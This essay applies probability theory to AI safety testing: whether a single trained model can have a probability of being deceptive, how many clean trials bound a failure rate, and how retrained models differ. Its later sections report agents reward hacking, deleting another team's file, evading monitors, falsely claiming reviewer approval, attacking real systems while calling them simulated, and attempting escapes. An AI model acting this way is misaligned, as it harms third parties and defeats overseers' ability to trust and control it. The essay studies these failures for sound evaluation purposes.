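Karl Popper wanted a probability that belongs to the single case and is still a fact about the world. He proposed that it is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A coin and a way of tossing it would have a propensity of ½ for heads even if someone tossed the coin only once and then melted it down. Dawid objects that there is little guidance on measuring a propensity except by counting frequencies. Some later versions of the theory refer only to long series of repetitions, so they don't help with a single case.

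If the chance lies in the set-up, we have to ask whether the set-up is the training process or the finished model. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, compares rolling a die with drawing a ball from an urn. A die with 100 faces, three of them grey, has a 3% propensity to land on grey, which we can discover by examining the die. If we draw a ball blindly from an urn in which 3% of the balls are grey, we also say there is a 3% probability that our ball is grey. But this number comes from the contents of the urn, not from any property of the ball, which already has a definite colour.

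A finished model resembles the die when it generates text. Its weights and temperature setting fix the probability of every possible answer, so p(θ*) is a good candidate for a propensity. But when the question is whether the model is deceptive, it resembles the ball. The training process may have had a 1% propensity to produce a deceptive model, but the finished model either is deceptive or is not. On this theory our sentence is false of the finished model, and the developer should say that the training process had a 1% chance of producing a deceptive one.

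Fuller doubts that medical outcomes are a matter of chance, because a heart attack results from definite mechanisms such as plaque build-up and clotting. A training run with a given seed and a fixed order of calculations is more clearly determined than a heart attack, so any chance must enter through the choice of seed or through uncontrolled details of the hardware.

Propensities also have trouble accounting for evidence from tests. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses the weather to illustrate Humphreys's paradox. If there is a probability of rain on Tuesday given Monday's weather, the mathematics usually also gives a probability of Monday's weather given rain on Tuesday. But Tuesday's rain has no tendency to produce Monday's weather. Developers often want this backward kind of probability, such as the probability that a model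 is deceptive given that it has passed a safety test. Passing the test did not make the model honest or deceptive, so this probability cannot be a propensity.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief, usually measured by betting. If my credence that a model is deceptive is 1%, I consider one cent a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. I can hold this credence even after training has settled the question, as long as I don't know the answer. On this view, it makes sense to say that a particular model has a 1% probability of being deceptive, but the statement expresses the speaker's uncertainty. Someone with different evidence could reasonably say 20% about the same model.

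Credences can obey the rules of probability and still be absurd. In Devanesan's example, someone could assign 99% to the sun exploding tomorrow and 1% to its not exploding without breaking those rules. Most defenders of credences therefore add principles that connect them to evidence. The best known is David Lewis's Principal Principle: if you know that the chance of an event is 60%, and have no other relevant information, your credence should be 60%.

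Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for reasoning from a frequency in a group to a probability for one of its members. If all we know about a model is that it was drawn at random from a population in which 1% of models are deceptive, our credence that it is deceptive should be 1%. That credence may need to change if we learn something more specific about the model.

Dawid calls a number an "expert assignment" if you should adopt it as your own credence when you learn it and nothing else. The same event can have several expert assignments, such as the population's 1% and the credence of a tester who started with your beliefs and then examined the model. Knowing only that the tester exists should not change your credence, because you expect the tester's number to be 1% on average.

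### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Direct inference needs an assumption about how the cases in a group are related. Frequentists usually require repeated trials under identical conditions. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a much weaker assumption, exchangeability, is enough. A sequence of trials is exchangeable for you if the order of the results makes no difference to your probabilities. If you consider seven coin tosses exchangeable, you give the same probability to every sequence with four heads and three tails.

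Exchangeable trials need not be identical. In Dawid's example, you know that some students taking an exam are brighter than others, but if you can't tell which, you may still treat their results as exchangeable. The trials also need not be independent for you. After seeing 75 heads in 100 tosses of an unfamiliar coin, you would probably expect heads on the next toss.

De Finetti proved that if you regard an endless sequence of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable, you must be certain that the frequency of "yes" will approach some limit p. You may not know p, but if you learned it, you would treat the trials as independent, each with probability p of "yes". For a particular series of n results containing k yeses, your probability is

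P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p), with the integral running from 0 to 1

where F is the distribution that describes your beliefs about p before the trials.

Populations A and B correspond to different choices of F. Suppose all the trials use one model and "yes" means a failure. If you know the model came from population A, F puts all its weight on p = 0.01. If you know it came from population B, F puts 99% of its weight on p = 0 and 1% on p = 1.

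Suppose a tester considers it equally likely that a model's failure rate is 0 or 1%. The tester's credence in a failure on the next trial is the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each is. It starts at 0.5% and falls to about 0.05% after 300 clean trials. The model's failure rate is still either 0 or 1%, because testing does not change it. A credence can be reasonable even if it differs from every possible value of the failure rate.

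The theorem applies only to exchangeable trials, and trials spread over several models usually aren't exchangeable. In population B, the probability that two trials both fail is 1% if they use the same model, but only 0.01% if they use two models drawn independently. Shuffling the trials can therefore change their joint probability, because it can change which ones share a model.

New information can destroy exchangeability. If you learn that one student in a class is particularly bright, the class's failure rate is no longer your probability that this student will fail, though it is still true of the class. Similarly, a developer can treat a set of newly trained models as exchangeable only until a test reveals something about one of them.

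### The reference class problem

Dawid extends the example to many students taking many exams. Suppose we want the probability that Karl will fail Statistics. We could use the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail Statistics. If students can retake exams indefinitely, we could also use the share of his attempts at Statistics that he fails. Each is an expert assignment, and they typically differ.

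For a model and a prompt, we can likewise look at how often the model fails on other prompts, how often other models fail on this prompt, or how often this model fails when we repeat the prompt. Repetition seems the most direct option for a single prompt, but it can mislead when each attempt affects the next. In Dawid's example, each failure damages Karl's confidence and makes the next failure more likely, while each pass does the opposite. His long-run failure rate then depends on what happens along the way, so it is not a fact about him at his first attempt. A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations does not have this problem, but a system that learns from its conversations could.

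An individual case belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. This is called the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its standard form, recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. But as we add details about a person, fewer others match, until the class contains only that person. Dawid sees no good reason to think that the frequencies would settle on a "deep" individual risk along the way. A deployed model likewise belongs to several classes, including models from the same recipe, models from the same developer, and models that passed a certain test.

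Critics usually raise the reference class problem against frequentists. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability each have a version of it. Subjectivists can avoid it by allowing any coherent credences, but they cannot say what is wrong with someone who expects the sun to explode. If they require credences to match frequencies, they have to say which reference class those frequencies should come from.

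Doctors routinely apply probabilities defined over groups to individual patients. Fuller discusses a chart that helps patients decide whether to take statins, which lower cholesterol. It shows that among 100 people at low risk, three will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and two will with it. Doctors turn the first figure into a 3% risk for the individual patient. Fuller argues that medicine treats this risk as a propensity, since a drug that "lowers your risk" is supposed to change something in your body, not just what your doctor believes.

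Fuller thinks it is a mistake to treat a group's average risk of heart attack, such as 3%, as each patient's own propensity. The average is a good estimate of most patients' propensities only if those propensities cluster around it. If heart attacks are fully determined, every patient has a propensity of 0% or 100%, and the 3% is wrong for everyone. Even common subgroups of patients have rates of heart attack or stroke that range from below 1% to above 50%. Fuller recommends treating the 3% as a credence, like our credence about a ball drawn from an urn.

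Devanesan replied that calling the number a credence does not solve the main problem, which is how the doctor should choose the number. A patient may belong to the population with the 3% rate, but she may also smoke, have diabetes or be an athlete. Each of these facts puts her in a class with a different rate, and nobody has statistics for the class of people who share everything we know about her.

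I think Devanesan is right about this, though the two agree that in the simplest case, where we know only the group's frequency, our credence should equal it. Devanesan also claims that sometimes no credence is rational, for example when a patient takes two drugs and we don't know how they interact. This seems too strong for anyone who has to make a decision. A developer with conflicting evidence about a model still has to release it or hold it back, and either choice involves a bet on how likely the model is to be deceptive.

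### Are group risk scores useless for individuals?

A dispute in forensic psychology shows how easily people can go wrong when measuring uncertainty about one member of a group. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts violent offenders into nine categories by personal history and other characteristics. Its users can estimate an offender's risk from the share of people in the same category who committed another violent act. The data in the dispute came from a little over 600 offenders, just under a third of whom had done so.

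In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke claimed that such estimates are "virtually meaningless" for individuals. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, examined their calculations. For the largest category, Hart and colleagues had given a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group's risk and 3% to 91% for an individual's risk. They obtained both from a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson:

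[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of people who reoffended, n is the number of people observed and z is 1.96. For the individual's interval, Hart and colleagues kept the group's p̂ but set n = 1. If p̂ is 35%, this gives 3% to 91%.

However, n is supposed to be the size of the sample that produced p̂, and one person can't produce an observed rate of 35%. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, illustrates the error with an example that Hart and colleagues had used themselves. A player draws a card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond. The chance of winning is 75%, but with n = 1 the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99%. A player who relied on this interval would be ignoring what is known about the deck and treating 75% as the rate observed in a single draw, which can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%.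 The player knows the chance of winning and is uncertain only about the result of the draw.

The members of a group may have different risks. Imrey and Dawid define the group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, just as E[p(θ)] is the average of p(θ). They add that individual risks are unobserved, and that a person's outcome does not fully determine their risk. But Hart and colleagues' interval depends only on p̂ and n, so it does not measure differences between members. It would be the same whether everyone in the category had a 35% risk or 35% were certain to reoffend and the rest were certain not to.

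Mossman also argues that group data are useful for decisions about single cases. He imagines two sisters, Mary and Kathy, who inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether a penny drawn from a given jar was minted in Denver, with a winning ticket paying a dollar. The results of their 618 bets exactly match the offender data, with jars in place of risk categories and Denver pennies in place of people who reoffended. In one jar they have found no Denver pennies in 11 draws. Mary does not conclude that the jar has none, and her method of estimation gives a fair ticket price of about four cents. She would be foolish to ignore the earlier draws just because the next bet concerns only one penny.

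The sisters can also disagree reasonably. After 111 draws from another jar, Mary considers 17 cents a fair price, but Kathy would gladly buy at that price. Kathy knows, as Mary does not, that Denver pennies became rarer over the years in which their aunt filled the jars. She therefore combines the results from all nine jars and reaches a higher estimate for this one.

I find Mossman's argument convincing for a single bet. In his example, though, the penny goes back into its jar after each bet, and the sisters bet on a new draw. A developer who deploys a model draws once and then, in effect, bets on the same penny in every conversation. As in population B, good and bad draws then have no chance to even out.

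Mossman does not defend every use of risk scores either. Reoffending rates differ between places, so statistics from one population may not apply to a person from another. Imrey and Dawid object only to the statistical argument that the scores must be useless, and they take no position on how courts should use them.

### From individual forecasts to groups

If a credence is personal, other people may wonder why they should care about it. Dawid answers by reasoning from individual cases to the group, rather than the reverse. He starts with a forecaster who assigns a probability to each case, such as rain on each day, and then compares the forecasts with what happens.

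Rain forecasts should at least be calibrated, meaning that over many days the average forecast should be close to the share of days on which it rains. This is easy to satisfy. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who always correctly says 0% or 100%. Dawid therefore requires calibration within every subset of days that we could select using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

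He proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both meet this stricter requirement, the difference between their forecasts must approach zero over time. Group frequencies therefore come close to determining individual probabilities, but only relative to a given body of information. For instance, if a forecaster knows only an offender's risk category, the right forecast is that category's rate of reoffending. The result also holds only in the limit, because we could change the forecasts for any finite number of people without violating the requirement, so no single person has a definite risk. No method guarantees such forecasts in general.

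A forecaster with more information should give different numbers. In population B, someone who knows only the recipe would say 1% for every model. Someone who has also tried each model once would say 0% for the ones that passed and 100% for the ones that failed. Both forecasters are calibrated, and the second one's numbers average 1% over the population. Dawid recommends using the more detailed information, provided we can still make well-calibrated forecasts with it. He does not think either forecaster's numbers could be closer to objective individual risks, because he believes "there are no such things".

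A forecaster's record could include models from many training recipes, since its cases don't have to be alike. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) likewise argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when we make many predictions, even though they can't solve it for one individual. But checking a forecast of 1% takes a long record. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 37% chance that none of 100 independent models turned out to be deceptive.

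## What does repeated sampling of the deployed model establish?

The failure rate of one fixed model is easier to learn than a probability that covers many models, because a tester can sample the same weights repeatedly instead of needing many models. Suppose a tester picks n inputs independently from the stated distribution, samples one output for each and counts x failures. Then x/n estimates p(θ*), with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, 30 failures in 3,000 trials give an estimate of 1% and a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Because the test uses only the deployed model, the tester doesn't need to know anything about the training recipe or the other models it could have produced, but the result gives no information about the variance between training runs.

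### No failures in n trials

Many safety tests end with no failures. The estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are then both 0, even though the result does not prove that the model never fails. A better approach is to find which failure rates would make such a result unlikely.

A model with failure rate p passes one trial with probability 1 − p and passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the streak does not rule out at the 95% level:

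(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials it is 0.1%, so a million uses could still produce up to 1,000 failures on average. Getting the limit down to one failure per million uses would take about three million clean trials, a known obstacle in testing safety-critical software. With one failure in the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

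The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a clean streak this long would occur less than 5% of the time. How confident a tester should be that this model's rate is below the limit also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who initially considered every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible would end up about 95% confident, but one who knew that the model came from population B would not.

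### Thirty answers to one prompt

The limit assumes independent trials on fresh inputs, but many tests repeat the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, for instance, sampled 20 answers from each model to every prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one adds less information than an answer to a new prompt.

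To work out how much less, let q be the probability that a particular prompt leads to a failure. It differs between prompts, and its mean is p. Two answers to the same prompt have covariance Var(q), just as two trials of a randomly chosen model had covariance equal to the variance of p(θ). A single trial has variance p(1 − p), so the correlation between two answers to the same prompt is

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

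If the n trials consist of k answers to each of n/k prompts, every trial is correlated with k − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, and the test is worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 100 prompts, 30 answers to each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 outputs are worth 3,000/15.5, or about 194. Further sampling hardly helps, since even an unlimited number of answers to those 100 prompts would be worth only 200 independent trials.

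A simple case gives the same result without the formula. Suppose the model fails half the time on a few bad prompts and never on the others, which puts ρ close to 0.5. Thirty answers to a bad prompt will almost certainly include a failure, so the test in effect checks 100 prompts. If no failures appear, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad prompts is about 3%. The model fails on half of its answers to those prompts, so the limit on the overall failure rate is about 1.5%. This is about fifteen times the 0.1% limit from treating the 3,000 outputs as independent.

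A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because the results don't vary. A cautious tester can take the number of prompts, rather than the number of answers, as the sample size, which here gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. This limit holds whatever the value of ρ, because thirty answers to a prompt are at least as likely to include a failure as one answer is.

Different prompts can be related too. *Identically Trained Language Models* includes 1,212 prompts that each put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 attack templates, so a single template that works on a model can cause failures across many prompts. Attempts by the same person are also related. The AI security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* figures for 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and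 succeeded 157,308 times, but all of the successes came from 1,179 people. The average success rate of 2.8% per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what either a skilled or an unskilled attacker will achieve.

### What one answer per prompt hides

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly shows how much the outcome depends on chance. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, on 876 harmful requests. At each temperature it sampled five answers per request, changing only the random seed, and another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, the label changed at least once for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the range was 4.9% to 12.0%, but some of those changes came from inconsistent labelling, including at least 9 of 81 in one model. The paper's headline range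 of 18% to 28% is higher because it also counts changes between temperatures.

Flip rates depend on how many answers the tester samples. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, five answers have a 23% chance of including both outcomes, and twenty answers have a 64% chance. Flip rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

The paper concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a single answer at temperature 1.0 agreed with the verdict from many samples only 90.3% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat prompts when classifying them individually. In estimating p(θ*), however, errors on single prompts average out, and the most efficient use of a fixed number of outputs is one answer to each of many prompts. A majority verdict can also understate risk. A request that a model refuses 17 times out of 20 counts as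 refused, but a user who repeats it ten times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one non-refusal.

Greedy decoding hides this risk almost completely. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer at temperature 1.0, greedy decoding will usually return a refusal every time, and the tester will record a rate of 0%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic tests therefore systematically underestimate how often rare but dangerous answers occur, and that determinism also helps attackers, because an attack that works once will keep working.

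Greedy decoding can understate or overstate the average failure rate. It overstates the rate for a request that the model usually fulfils but sometimes refuses. *The Instability of Safety* found that full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because more random answers were less coherent and so less useful. Testers should use the same temperature as the deployed system. If a product always decodes greedily, it should be tested that way, because a failure rate measured at temperature 1.0 doesn't apply to it.

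### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan publishes failure rates for individual models. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

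The results in early December 2026 covered 20 models and ranged from under 1% to over 60%:

| Model | Developer | Attempts with cheating, mean of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
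| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each percentage is the share of attempts in which one released model cheated on Gray Swan's own scenarios, with every scenario weighted equally. It estimates p(θ*) for that distribution of inputs, not the population average of the recipe that produced the model or the share of a customer's tasks on which the agent would cheat. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but one scenario out of 25 is 4%, so the figure must be a share of attempts.

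The intervals are wide. Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, roughly as precise as an estimate from 140 independent attempts. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but a customer should give little weight to a gap of one or two percentage points.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide uneven behaviour. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 0.8% of its attempts at every scenario, but also if it cheated in 20% of its attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see a failure rate of 20%.

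### Inputs missing from the test

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose instead that a share w of real uses is of a kind that the test never includes. The test puts no limit on the failure rate for those uses. If L is the limit for the kinds it does include, the limit for all uses together is

(1 − w)L + w

After 3,000 trials without a failure, L is 0.1%. If 1% of real uses are of an untested kind (w = 1%), the overall limit is about 1.1%, or at most about 11,000 failures in a million uses. More trials of the tested kinds reduce L but don't change w.

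Failure rates can rise sharply when the tasks or the environment change. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes that made the test environments harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. A test set of easy, well-secured tasks would therefore understate how often a model cheats on harder or less secure ones.

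Other agents can affect the failure rate even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new task with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier submissions. A failure rate measured on agents working alone could be badly wrong for a team. The team's failures would also not be independent, so a long period without failures could end with many at once.

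Testers can avoid the mismatch by sampling real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and from the traffic of the research organisation Transluce. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. In some of these cases, agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Because people actually assigned these tasks, the rates are more relevant to similar users than rates from invented scenarios. But this method works only after deployment, when the failures have already affected someone.

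### When a model takes reality for a test

The test setting can change what a model does. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told to retrieve hidden information from a practice machine in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as simulated.

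Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 attempts at evaluation tasks in which a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents took place in six of those attempts, or about 4 in 100,000. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with similar features, including a task with no permitted solution, and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of attempts.

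Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the review's 4 in 100,000 and the simulation's 82%. The review counted break-ins to real systems, while the simulation counted a wider range of harmful actions. The review also pooled different models and exercises, whereas the simulation recreated the conditions of the incidents. Neither number is a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic warned that the 82% was probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another AI system ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also did not know how often the simulated conditions arise in deployment.

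Every time Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in the simulations, it had first correctly described the situation as simulated. The results therefore don't show what these models would do if they thought the targets were real. Mythos 5's behavior gives some reason for concern. When Anthropic replayed the original incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

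Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. If a model misbehaved only when it saw no sign of a test, it would pass every ordinary test, however many trials were run. The 3/n limit applies only to inputs with the same cues as the test. Before extending it to real use, a tester needs separate evidence that the cues make little difference, for example from sampling real traffic or removing the cues one at a time.

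### The model and the product

Testers often examine a model without the safeguards that surround it in use. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off the classifiers meant to block unauthorised activity to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI also disabled the safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. These tests estimate a failure rate for the same weights in a different system from the one deployed.

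If a filter stopped 90% of failures of every kind, the product would fail a tenth as often as the model alone. But filters may work least well in the situations where the model behaves worst. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents it examined but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products, however, would have stopped all three incidents reported in July. The simplest way to find the deployed system's failure rate is to sample the system as users receive it, with the same interface, prompts, tools and filters.

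### Failures too rare to sample

A deployed model may answer billions of queries, so failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size can still happen often. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

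Jones and colleagues use the probability q that a particular query produces the behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a q of one in a million. Sampling would rarely reveal this, but a tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce a specific harmful sentence in response. Jones and colleagues mostly used such calculations, then looked at how the highest values of q grow as the number of queries increases.

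The method first converts each q to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory predicts that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S equal to 1/n and solve for ψ.

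In an invented example, the riskiest query in a hundred has a q of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has a q of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who has never seen a failure would therefore forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

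To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

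The forecast reaches far beyond the 3/n limit, but it assumes that the line fitted to ten queries continues into a region nobody has tested. If a few queries contain a trigger that works completely differently from the rest, such as a secret password, it can't be detected from the other queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They considered attackers who send many independent queries, but not attackers who adapt after each refusal.

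### Updates

A measured failure rate applies only to the weights θ* that were tested, and developers replace the weights. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider may silently put a new version behind the same model name. OpenAI warns users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. Without such a notice, a tester may pool failure-free trials from two different models as if they came from one.

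A small change in version number can come with a large change in behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5. In another set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its isolated environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. If Anthropic also ran that test 150 times, seeing no escape attempts is still consistent with a rate of up to 2%.

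Trials run before an update are evidence about the updated model only if the update left the tested behaviour nearly unchanged. A tester can check this for common failures by rerunning the old test, but rare failures require many more trials. If an update doubled a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a tester would need about 23,500 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

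## How much do models retrained from the same recipe differ?

Sampling one model, however many times, does not show how much its failure rate differs from those of other models trained from the same recipe. Measuring that difference requires running the recipe again and comparing the models. Researchers have done this many times with small models and occasionally with large ones, and the size of the differences depends heavily on which quantity they compared.

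The idea that one recipe can yield importantly different models predates today's chatbots. In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a recipe underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other respects. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chi-Wei Chang and three colleagues, reviews this earlier work. In that work, two runs that differed only in their seed could reach nearly the same overall accuracy but disagree on individual predictions and on measures of bias. MultiBERTs, also from 2022, and similar suites let researchers separate the effects of the pretraining seed from those of the fine-tuning seed. Changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed did, but it also shifted measures of bias. The models in these studies were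 much smaller than current ones and had not learned to refuse harmful requests.

### Benchmark scores

A score averaged over thousands of questions can be almost the same in every run. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-weight models on the same 210 billion tokens (fragments of text) in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of 10,042 questions about how a described situation continues, the models averaged 70.08% with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.89% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or about three problems. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score on HellaSwag and 15% on HumanEval.

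This contrast comes partly from the length of the tests, because differences on single questions largely cancel over 10,000 questions but not over 164. It also depends on the measure. When Madaan and colleagues scored HumanEval by how improbable the correct programs were under each model, instead of by how many problems each model solved, the relative spread of the same ten models was below 1%. But programmers who use a model care whether its code works, and the relative spread is larger for the number of problems solved.

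These figures probably understate how much whole models differ, because the ten runs shared their data order and nobody post-trained them.

A training run can go wrong even when the recipe is ordinary. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of a small language model that differed only in starting weights and data order. It compares them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The average over all eight is about 23, which is worse than six of the models.

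### Next-word predictions

Two models with the same average score may get different questions right. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured disagreement one token at a time, using five seeds at each of the five sizes in van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias suite. Let P(w | s) be the probability that one model gives to the token w after the text s, and P′(w | s) the probability from a model with another seed. The disagreement after s is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

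KL = Σ P(w | s) log [P(w | s) / P′(w | s)], summed over all tokens w

This measure is zero if both models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions move apart. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text they had not used for training.

Disagreement between the models fell, rose, and then slowly fell again during training. For roughly the first 16 steps, every model still gave nearly equal probability to all tokens. By about step 256, the models had learned how common each word is, which does not depend on the seed, and their predictions had become much more alike. They then began to use context, each in a different way, and disagreement rose sharply until about step 2,000, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. After that, disagreement declined slowly, but faster in larger models. The smallest models finished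 training about as far apart as they had been at the start.

The final disagreement also varied with the type of word. Models with different seeds made similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words they ended up further apart than before training. This is plausibly because the training data contain enough examples of common words for every run to learn the same thing about them, while the few examples of a rare word leave more room for different solutions.

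The largest models in this experiment had 410 million weights. Larger models tended to agree more, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend continues in models a thousand times that size.

### Refusals in 150 models

The most detailed evidence about a safety behaviour comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested whether models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, would refuse the same requests. They started with 75 publicly released base models of 1 billion weights each, made from 25 recipes that differed in their pretraining data, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the training examples, which gave 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful requests 20 times, and a separate language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

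This gives every model 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation r between their lists of rates. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two copies of the same model would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this noise, they compared each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones, which gives a reliability ρ between 0 and 1. The corrected correlation between two models is

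r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

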